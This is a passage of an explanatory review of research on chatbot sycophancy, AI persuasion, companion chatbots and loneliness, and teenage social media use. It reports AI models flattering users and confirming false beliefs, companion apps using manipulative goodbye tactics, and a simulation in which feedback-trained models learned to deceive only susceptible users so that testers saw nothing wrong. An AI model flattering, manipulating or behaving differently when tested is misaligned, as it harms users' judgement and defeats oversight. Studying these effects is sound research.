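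Other models flatter users too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models requests for advice and descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts. The models affirmed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

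In three experiments with 2,405 people, the researchers tested how this affects the person asking. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with forum users that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

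| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher with flattery | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The 10% fall is about half a point on a seven-point scale. People trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. Neither a warm tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI changed how much the flattery affected their judgement. The effect was stronger in people who thought their adviser was objective. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point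 of view, which may explain the effect.

Every group in these experiments received advice, so some of the gap may come from frank replies making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, and nobody knows how many people went on to apologise. In the live experiment, the researchers could not tell who had been at fault, so some of the people who became more convinced they were right may have been correct.

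A simulation from before the GPT-4o update suggested that training on approval could lead to worse behavior than general flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a tester who wasn't susceptible would have seen nothing wrong.

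Later work with real users supports part of this. OpenAI's update showed that people's ratings can push a released model towards flattery, and the company also found that memory sometimes makes flattery worse. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar incentive at Anthropic, where users of the Claude chatbot gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations that risked weakening their judgement. Even a model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes preferred the riskier reply. But none of these studies shows a released model singling out susceptible people. OpenAI described a general change in its model's behaviour, and the evidence of targeting still comes from simulation.

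### How chatbots win arguments

Flattering chatbots tell users what they already want to believe, but researchers have also tested whether chatbots can change people's minds. Kobi Hackenburg's team found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) that how developers trained and prompted a model affected its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the individual did. Conversations dense with information were especially persuasive. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

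This weakens the common fear that a chatbot is persuasive mainly because of what it knows about the person it is talking to. It gives more support to the fear that a model trained by a campaign only to win people over could make more false claims, even if nobody at the campaign had asked it to lie.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer set of experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics. Relative to that group, the AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions, 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament and 4.7 for ordinary members of the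 public. The debaters had helped choose the topics, and the researchers had paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered them prizes of up to £1,000.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This improved their results by only one point, which could have been chance. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply in a short conversation.

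In another experiment, the AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. But everyone in these studies had agreed to a conversation and was presumably reading the replies, whereas a voter can ignore a 294-word message from a stranger.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with a chatbot lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, even though such beliefs have a reputation for resisting argument. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this study as an example of how well fact-filled conversation can work, but they also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether a chatbot weakens or strengthens these beliefs depends on what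 its developer or user has set it to argue.

### When people hand over their judgement

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' thinking. Experiments can't show how often this happens in everyday use. One Claude model screened out conversations where this was unlikely, such as requests for help with code. Another rated the rest for whether they could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's values with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. The approximate rates below come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

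| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude for moral verdicts | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

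Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate for one of the three risks, compared with under 1% of those about software. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually did so by endorsing what the user already thought, and less often by making things up.

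These ratings describe a conversation's potential for harm, but the researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to have taken a step that didn't reflect their values. Typically, these users had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." The true rates could be higher, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

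Errors by the rating model could also push up the rates for severe cases. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level, but on a four-level scale that would count "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly marked 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting beliefs, those errors would make up about two-thirds of that category. When looking for users who treated Claude as their master, for example, the model also wrongly flagged users who had ordered Claude to call *them* "Master".

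Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't explain the rise. It could reflect a change in Claude, in the people who use it, or in their reasons for leaving a rating.

### Which findings amount to manipulation

Manipulation, as defined earlier, is influence that exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it, whether or not anyone intended it. The goodbye tactics are the clearest examples. A companion that pleads or pretends to grab someone's arm gives that person no information about whether to stay. The hint of something to come works by withholding information, and in the experiment Jessie sent it whether or not there was anything to add. "You're leaving already?" is a weaker example, because friends say it too. Excluding every reply of that kind still leaves at least 246 manipulative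 replies out of 1,000 on the five apps.

Flattery isn't always manipulation. A chatbot that tells users they were right because the evidence supports them is informing them. But when it sides with people whom nearly anyone else would consider at fault, and barely mentions the other person, it appeals to their wish to be right and leaves out what they would need to judge for themselves. This fits the definition of manipulation, even if the only cause is a badly weighted training signal. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that such replies lead to different judgements than frank ones do, but not how much they change the judgements of people who would otherwise have asked nobody.

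Most of the political persuasion does not count as manipulation. Accurate and relevant facts inform people, even when they shift opinion by 13 points or a chatbot uses them to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. False claims are different because they exploit the trust of readers who can't check them. The volume of information is harder to classify. Someone who receives nearly 300 words at once may weigh the arguments, or may assume that a long answer must be a good one. Researchers could learn more by removing the inaccurate claims, or giving people time to check them, and measuring how much of the effect remains.

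Anthropic wrote that the users in its study "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for verdicts and scripts and Claude provides them. This seems right for scripts, since writing a message that someone has asked for doesn't bypass their judgement, even if they later regret sending it. It is less convincing when Claude confirms a false belief, because a person who asks "am I wrong?" has not asked to be misled. Anthropic also has an interest in attributing much of the cause to its users. User ratings are unlikely to expose the problem. People who seemed to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave fewer thumbs-up than average, but those who had acted on false beliefs mostly kept believing them and continued to rate the conversations favourably.

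## Does regular conversation with AI make people lonelier?

A companion chatbot briefly relieved loneliness in De Freitas's experiments, but these lasted a week at most. Longer studies, of two weeks to a year, have mostly found no lasting benefit, and the largest randomised trial found harm. The effects seem to be small, however, and the studies addressed different questions. Researchers gave people a chatbot in some, varied how warm the chatbot was in one, took AI away in another, and in others surveyed people who had made their own choices about using AI.

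### Giving people a chatbot

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, gave all 981 participants in their four-week trial a chatbot, so they could compare kinds of use but had no group without one. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and those who chose to talk for longer ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything. Because topics were randomly assigned, this difference is better evidence of cause than the link with heavy use.

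*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the chatbot Replika or play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Word games make a sensible comparison because they are also a solitary daily activity that involves typing. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done their task, which they did 6.6 days a week on average. Among the 155 who finished, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure of how people feel about their relationships and community.

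The Replika users did report a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks (about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 for the word-game players), but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Users who attributed more humanlike qualities, such as consciousness, to Replika also reported larger effects on their relationships, usually for the better, but they did not score higher on social health. Testimonials from users of companion chatbots should therefore be treated with caution, because people can sincerely believe that a chatbot has improved their social lives when their questionnaire answers show no improvement.

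Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities on the messaging app Discord for two weeks. One group chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers built to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Another group texted a randomly chosen first-year student, and the third wrote one sentence in a journal. UBC Psychology reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Those who chatted with Sam felt less negative after a chat than the journal writers did after writing, but these small improvements in mood did not reduce their loneliness over the two weeks.

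Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot never gives them the chance to do so. This idea is appealing, but it is in tension with De Freitas's theory that companions hook people by appearing to need care. Sam was a good listener but didn't appear to need care, so the trial doesn't show whether a needier chatbot would have satisfied the students' wish to help or merely exploited it.

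Another, simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. After the study, the students paired with a person were the most likely to keep up the routine. The researchers stress that they did not find chatbots harmful, and that students have many chances to meet people, so the results may not apply to isolated older adults.

Neither the Replika trial nor the Canadian one was large enough to reliably detect a small effect. In a simple comparison of two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations (SD). This is 0.45 SD for the Replika trial and 0.40 SD for the Canadian one. If daily chats raised loneliness by 0.10 SD, trials of this size would detect it only about one time in ten. Their results are therefore good evidence against a large effect in either direction, but compatible with a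 small harm or a small benefit.

### Four weeks of personal conversations in France

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), three French economists ran a trial big enough to find small effects. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with any generative AI tool they liked. The other half carried on as usual. The sample had 12,365 people, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

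The people asked to talk to AI became lonelier than the comparison group. They were also less satisfied with their lives and reported more depressive feelings. They were more socially isolated too, as they ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan the economists wrote before the trial, describes how chatbots might help or harm people. Talking to a chatbot might help people sort out their feelings, or it might encourage them to ruminate, going over their problems repeatedly without resolving them. It might also give them the confidence to see others, or it might become a convenient substitute. The results match the more pessimistic prediction on both questions, but they don't show which mechanism was responsible, since people who ruminate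 may also see others less. Louis Fréget told Fortune that he could imagine conversations with AI reinforcing people's grievances. That would fit the experiments on flattery, but it was his conjecture.

The size of the harm matters because an effect could be statistically significant in this trial yet too small for anyone to notice in daily life. The economists calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 SD. However, they compared everyone they had asked to talk to AI with everyone they hadn't, whether or not people did as asked. This protects the comparison from bias but understates the effect on those who complied. Suppose the request raised the share of people having daily personal chats by 50 percentage points and raised average loneliness by 0.05 SD. If it affected only the people who began these chats because of it, their loneliness rose by an average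 of 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 SD.

The comparison group could also continue using AI. Its members were to keep a private note of the days when they discussed personal matters with a chatbot, according to the trial's public registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026). The trial therefore compares having more of these conversations with having fewer, and it relies on people's own count of them.

A bigger weakness is that the comparison group had no task. Having to discuss their feelings every day for a month may make people more aware of what is wrong in their lives, whether they use ChatGPT or a diary. Some evidence suggests that the topic matters. Fang and colleagues found slightly more loneliness among people assigned personal topics. In a British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics with an AI for a month had slightly worse emotional health afterward (0.06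 SD) than those who discussed politics. Everyone in these comparisons talked to an AI, so the differences came from what they talked about.

The French trial is nonetheless the best evidence so far that asking ordinary adults to confide in a chatbot every day does not make them less lonely. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot, rather than the daily confiding, made them worse off.

### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

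Kirk and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot does more to form a relationship. They varied this behavior by changing the model's internal workings rather than its prompt, because it is difficult to write a prompt that asks for exactly half as much warmth as another, and users can get a model to ignore its instructions.

As a language model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that makes a model behave in a more relationship-seeking way when added to its activations. The operation is simple:

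steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, behaves normally. At λ = 1 it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and confides in the user. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers used five doses, spaced evenly from −1 to 1, and first checked with 297 people that each step up made the model seem more relationship-seeking but no less coherent.

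They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized the topic (emotional or political) and whether the model could remember earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

Addiction researchers distinguish between *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, and *wanting* it, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something that pleases them less and less. Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens with chatbots by asking people for ratings from 0 to 100. After each chat, people rated how engaging and likeable the model was, and each week they rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended.

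In the first session, people rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, about half because people had tired of the warm versions and half because they had grown to like the cold ones. At no point did people find the warm versions more helpful.

By contrast, attachment grew. Over the month, people were about 6 points sadder about ending conversations with the warm versions. This sadness increased by about 2 points a week for all versions, and a little faster for the warmer ones. Warm versions also increased people's interest in having an AI companion in future by about 6 points. At the end of the study, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model. The 44% who did had reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (66 compared with 36).

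Fading excitement and growing attachment are normal in a good friendship too. The researchers were concerned because people also felt less connected and understood as the weeks went by, and this decline was faster with the warmer versions. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that people will miss a warm chatbot than that they crave it more each day.

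The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by whether they came to like the AI more or less and whether they came to want it more or less. They found that 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependence. But if both trends were pure noise, each group would contain about a quarter of participants. The comparison between versions is more informative. About 4 more people in every 100 showed this pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. The difference was about 9 in every 100 between warm versions that discussed emotional topics and cold ones that discussed politics.

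Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth of around λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would sit at about 0.28 and that models have been getting warmer each year, so companies may be approaching the level that produces the most attachment. Users' first impressions overstate how much they will like a warm model after a month, so a company that trains on ratings of single conversations will tend to make its model too warm even for its users' enjoyment.

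People who talked to the warm version of the chatbot were not measurably lonelier than those who talked to the cold version. The researchers combined questionnaires on loneliness and social contact into one score, and the two groups differed by only 0.04 SD, with a 95% interval of −0.02 to 0.10. This is good evidence that warmth has little effect on loneliness within a month. It is weaker evidence about whether people should talk to a chatbot at all, because both groups did. The researchers also compared the daily users with people who had a single conversation, and found that daily emotional conversations did not improve emotional health. This comparison is less reliable because they had not randomly assigned people to one study or the other.

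### Taking AI away

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, instead ran an experiment in which people gave up AI. Those who gave it up for two weeks were less lonely (by 0.10 SD), had more frequent contact with others in person (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD) than those who gave it up for a day.

With a difference of 0.10 SD, a randomly chosen person who gave up AI would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. This assumes the groups began with the same bell-shaped spread of scores, and comes from Φ(0.10/√2) ≈ 0.53, where Φ is the share of a bell curve lying below a given value. Comparing how much each person's loneliness changed gives a slightly higher figure, because changes over two weeks vary less than people's overall levels do. If scores before and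 after have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 54%.

About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, rather than for company. Practical use could save time that people then spend with others, or it could remove the reasons they had for talking to others.

The trial's results favour the second possibility. Participants described asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues, and 8% of those who wrote about their social lives mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. About 19% described seeking out more interaction in general. They did this without a significant change in the time they spent working. But 9% credited having more free time or fewer distractions, which might also have resulted from giving up any popular app, and 42% noticed little or no change.

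If lost requests for help are the cause, people who use AI the most each day should benefit the most from stopping, but they didn't. The benefit was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account longer, and the researchers suggest that AI had become a bigger part of these people's routines. That is possible, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and a replication would make it much more convincing.

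The main result is also rather uncertain. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. Repeated surveys made their estimate more precise than that plan implies, but significant effects in trials with limited power tend to be overestimates. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

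More people also dropped out of the comparison group, where 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% of those who gave up AI for two weeks. Money may explain the difference, because complying earned the people who gave up AI an $80 bonus and the comparison group $5.71. If the people who left the comparison group had busy social lives, those who remained would look lonelier than they should, which would exaggerate the benefit of quitting. The researchers got similar estimates after reweighting the data to account for the dropouts, but reweighting can only correct for differences they had measured. On the other hand, full abstinence might have had a larger effect, because 19% of the people who finished the two weeks had used AI when they weren't supposed to.

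Two weeks after the trial ended, the people who had given up AI were still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 SD, a larger difference than at the end of the trial. They also reported using AI less than the comparison group, but the account records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. If they had gone back to their old habits, it is odd that the benefit grew. Perhaps they kept up the contacts they had made. But only about seven in ten of the original participants answered this last survey, so the increase could simply reflect who responded.

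### Following people who choose for themselves

Trials last weeks, while people may use a chatbot for years. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. 404 Media reports that the researchers surveyed participants once a quarter. Elizabeth Dunn was also the senior researcher on the trial with Sam.

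The result depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Both findings may be right. A person could feel more isolated from one season to the next while their sense of having friends and belonging somewhere hardly changed. Answers to a single question also vary more, so researchers can more easily detect short-lived changes but also mistake noise for change. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Participants chose how much to use chatbots, so an event such as a divorce could also have increased both use and loneliness.

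Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao, who also led the deactivation trial, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users at a single point in time, and 244 of them donated their chats. Fewer than 12% said they used the app mainly for companionship. Yet just over half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the donated chats involved seeking emotional or social support, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Surveys that ask people why they use a chatbot probably undercount companionship.

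Heavier AI use initially appeared to be associated with higher well-being. But among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, it was associated with lower well-being, most strongly when they used it for companionship. People more willing to share sensitive information also reported lower well-being.

This result is discouraging for the argument that companions help those who have nobody else, but it doesn't refute it. An isolated person having a terrible year has more reason to use a companion heavily and tell it painful things, so low well-being may lead to heavy use rather than result from it. The researchers also measured thriving, a broad form of well-being, rather than loneliness, so their data don't support the phrase "worsen loneliness" in the headline. A survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes did measure loneliness, and found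 that use did not directly predict it. Loneliness was more closely related to personality, social network size and problematic use.

The same ambiguity affects national surveys. The French research centre CRÉDOC (2026) found that 23% of people under 40 had used AI for psychological support or as a friend or lover, and that this use was associated with feeling lonely.

### Why the studies disagree

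The trials conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they compared chatbots with different things and could detect effects of very different sizes.

| Trial | What people did | Comparison | Effect on loneliness | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatted with Replika for 21 days | Word games | No significant difference | About 0.45 SD |
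| UBC Psychology | Chatted with Sam for two weeks | One-sentence journal | No significant difference | About 0.40 SD |
| Fréget and colleagues | Had personal chats with AI for 28 days | Life as usual | Higher | About 0.06 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | Chatted with a warm AI for four weeks | A cold AI | No significant difference (combined with social contact) | About 0.09 SD |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI for two weeks | Gave it up for one day | 0.10 SD lower | 0.3 SD (the planned figure) |

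The French and Stanford trials had consistent results. One found that more conversation with AI meant more loneliness and less contact with people, and the other found that less AI meant less loneliness and more contact. The trials that found no difference either were too small to contradict these results or, in the case of Kirk and colleagues, compared one chatbot with another.

The choice of comparison could also hide an effect. If spending ten minutes alone with a screen every day makes people slightly less sociable, Wordle would do this as much as Replika, and a trial comparing the two would find no difference. Comparing a chatbot with ordinary life would reveal the harm, but researchers could wrongly attribute it to the AI.

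Whether people wanted a chatbot also matters. The French economists asked people to confide in AI whether or not it appealed to them, and some may have found this a chore or a reminder of their troubles. People who seek out a companion might benefit more from it, or they might be the most likely to withdraw into it. Surveys of existing users include these people but can't separate the chatbot's effects from their reasons for using it. Asking existing users to stop only partly solves this problem, because it leaves out those who refuse.

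Participants' expectations are a problem for nearly all the trials. People who give up ChatGPT have probably heard that technology makes people lonely, and may look for signs that they feel better. People told to talk to a machine about their feelings may conclude that they must be lonely. This is less of a problem for the trial by Kirk and colleagues, because each participant saw only one version of the model and couldn't compare it with the others. Expectations are also less likely to affect how many dinners people say they ate alone than how lonely they say they feel, though people still have to remember those dinners and report them honestly. Researchers could check these reports against location data or call records.

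The choice of outcome can even reverse a study's conclusion. The chatbot Sam improved students' moods but left their loneliness unchanged, so it would have looked like a success if the trial had measured only mood. In the Stanford trial, loneliness fell and mood stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues combined loneliness and social contact into one measure, so an AI that made people feel less lonely while they saw fewer friends might have appeared to have no effect.

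No trial here ran longer than four weeks, and the effects could grow or shrink after that. In the Stanford experiment, the gap in daily social contact between the two groups widened throughout the two weeks, which suggests that people need time to get back into the habit of meeting others and asking them questions. If so, the two-week result understates what they would gain from a longer break. But participants may also have made an extra effort because they knew the experiment would end soon, and a person who gave up AI for a year might settle into asking a search engine instead of a friend.

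## Are adolescents at particular risk?

Adolescents could be at particular risk because an hour on a feed or with a chatbot affects them more than it affects an adult, because they spend more hours there, or because they have less protection when something goes wrong. The right remedy depends on the reason. Starting to use them later might help a 12-year-old who is unusually sensitive to feeds, but it would do little for a 16-year-old who is taking bad advice from a chatbot and has told nobody.

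### Hours on social media

Teenagers spend a lot of time on social media. In the Youth Endowment Fund's *Children, violence and vulnerability* (2026), a survey of nearly 10,000 teenagers in England and Wales, 13- to 17-year-olds reported spending an average of 4.3 hours a day on it, about a quarter of their waking hours. The average rose from 3.8 hours at 13 to 4.8 hours at 17.

*Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* (Pickavance, O'Nions and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 in the English city of Bradford. Half reported spending more than 3.4 hours a day on social media. Children under 13 aren't supposed to have accounts, but 81% of the 12-year-olds used at least one of the five most popular apps. Most pupils (77%) said social media connected them with friends, and 57% reported none of the bad experiences on the researchers' list.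 The most common bad experience, reported by 16%, was being the subject of unpleasant posts.

Neither survey included adults. They show that teenagers' exposure is high, but not that it is higher than that of people in their twenties.

### Is there a sensitive age?

A US National Academies expert committee said in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The committee still saw reasons for concern, because adolescents are more sensitive to rewards and have less mature control over their emotions. But most of its evidence came from surveys that compared different people at a single point in time.

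A review by Samantha Teague's team of 153 studies that followed children over time linked social media use to more depression, self-injurious thoughts and substance use, among other problems, according to HealthDay's *Digital media tied to risks for child, adolescent mental health and development* (2026). The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.21, so social media use accounted for about 1% to 4% of the variation in these outcomes. The links were stronger in early adolescence and in more recent studies. One critic quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) thought weak methods had probably inflated even these small figures.

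*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at age. It used yearly surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne, followed from age 9 to 19. For each age from 12 to 18, the researchers compared the mental health of heavy and light social media users a year later. They adjusted for depression, anxiety, bullying, parental support, sleep and exercise, all measured the year before.

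Across adolescence, those who used social media for more than two hours a day were about 6 percentage points more likely to have high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than one hour. The gap was widest at ages 12 and 13 and roughly half as large at later ages.

| Problem a year later | Extra cases per 100 girls, ages 12–13 (95% interval) | Extra cases per 100 boys, ages 12–13 (95% interval) |
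|---|---|---|
| High depressive symptoms | 10.8 (2.7 to 18.9) | 7.2 (0.7 to 13.7) |
| Poor well-being | 10.6 (2.8 to 18.4) | 6.2 (−1.1 to 13.4) |
| High anxiety | Close to zero | 6.5 (0.7 to 12.3) |
| Self-harm | 6.6 (−0.1 to 13.2) | 7.1 (−1.3 to 15.4) |

The difference between younger and older adolescents is less certain than it may appear from the table. The interval for depressive symptoms in girls aged 12 and 13 runs from 2.7 to 18.9, so the true figure could easily be half the estimate, and no larger than at 17. About half of the girls reported heavy use by 17 or 18, but it was rare at 12, so the children who were heavy users at that age may have differed from their classmates in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as having less supervision. These children were also 12 in the mid-2010s, when the apps were very different.

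A 2022 British study led by Amy Orben provides some independent support. Orben's team compared each adolescent with themselves from one year to the next. Girls who increased their social media use between 11 and 13 were less satisfied with their lives a year later. For boys, the same pattern appeared at 14 and 15, whereas the Melbourne boys seemed most at risk at 12 and 13. Vijayakumar and colleagues also cite several studies that found no difference by age. Early adolescence is still the best candidate for a sensitive period, particularly in girls, but the evidence is far from conclusive.

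None of this research compares adolescents with adults. The 2020 deactivation experiments compared adults of different ages, but the results differed by platform. Younger users gained most from quitting Instagram, and older users gained most from quitting Facebook.

### Girls and boys

The French health agency ANSES concluded in *Safeguard social media use to protect the health of adolescents* that social media harms girls more than boys in every respect it examined. Two of its reasons are that girls use social media more and that they prefer highly visual platforms. These are differences in exposure, which could explain greater harm even if girls are no more sensitive to a given hour of use. In Bradford, the median girl reported 3.4 hours of use a day and the median boy 2.8.

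Lien and Feng (2026), in *Social Media Use and Mental Health in Adolescents and Young Adults*, combined 59 studies with almost 550,000 participants, whose average age was 16.6. They found that the strength of the link between social media use and mental health did not differ significantly by gender. This is broadly consistent with the French agency's conclusion if girls are worse affected mainly because they spend more time on these platforms.

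The Melbourne figures also depend on how one counts. For depressive symptoms at 12 and 13, the risk for heavy users was 1.72 times the risk for light users among girls, and 2.18 times among boys. Dividing the extra risk by the ratio minus one gives the risk for light users:

- **Girls:** 10.8 / 0.72 = 15 in 100 light users, and so about 26 in 100 heavy users.
- **Boys:** 7.2 / 1.18 = 6 in 100 light users, and so about 13 in 100 heavy users.

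Heavy use was associated with a larger proportional increase in depression among boys, but a larger number of extra cases among girls, because more girls were depressed to begin with. A health ministry that wants to prevent as many cases as possible would focus first on girls, but parents have no reason to think boys are immune.

### Compulsion and hours

Total screen time may be the wrong measure of adolescents' risk. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025) analysed four years of data on 4,285 American children who were about 10 at the start. "Addictive" use included feeling unable to stop, being distressed without the device and using it to escape from problems (Weill Cornell Medicine, *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time*). From the age of 11, nearly a third of the children used social media or phones increasingly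 compulsively.

Children whose compulsive use of social media was rising were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those whose compulsive use stayed low. Those whose compulsive use climbed to a high peak were 2.39 times as likely. Total screen time at age 10 predicted none of the outcomes. According to the Columbia University Irving Medical Center, the researchers argued that prevention should focus on addictive use rather than total screen time. But one of them, J. John Mann, added that nobody yet knows whether children with addictive use need less access or none.

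The comparison between compulsive use and hours of use wasn't quite fair. The researchers measured screen time once, when the children were 10, but tracked compulsive use over the second, third and fourth years of the study, much closer to the outcomes. A questionnaire about distress and escaping from problems will also pick up children who already have problems. HealthDay's *Higher social media use tied to subsequent depressive symptoms in youth* (2025) reports that hours did matter in the American study that Ferguson dismissed as statistical noise, which followed the same cohort.

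*Beyond social media time*, a school survey of 1,364 adolescents aged 11 to 19, has a similar difficulty. It found no significant link between time on social media and suicidal thoughts after accounting for depressive symptoms, physical complaints and how much the adolescents disclosed about themselves online. But if long hours contribute to suicidal thoughts by making adolescents depressed, accounting for depression would hide that effect.

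Compulsive use and long hours online often occur in the same people. In the Italian study *Social support and social comparison tendencies predict trajectories*, about a quarter of the adolescents had both the highest scores for social media addiction and the heaviest use of TikTok, around five hours a day. They also tended to have less support from other people. Low support and heavy use can therefore reinforce each other, although lonely teenagers may simply have more free time.

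Parents can still learn from this work that a child's distress at putting the phone down is probably a better warning sign than total screen time. That distress may indicate which children to worry about, but it doesn't show that curing the compulsion would prevent the harm.

### Trials with school pupils

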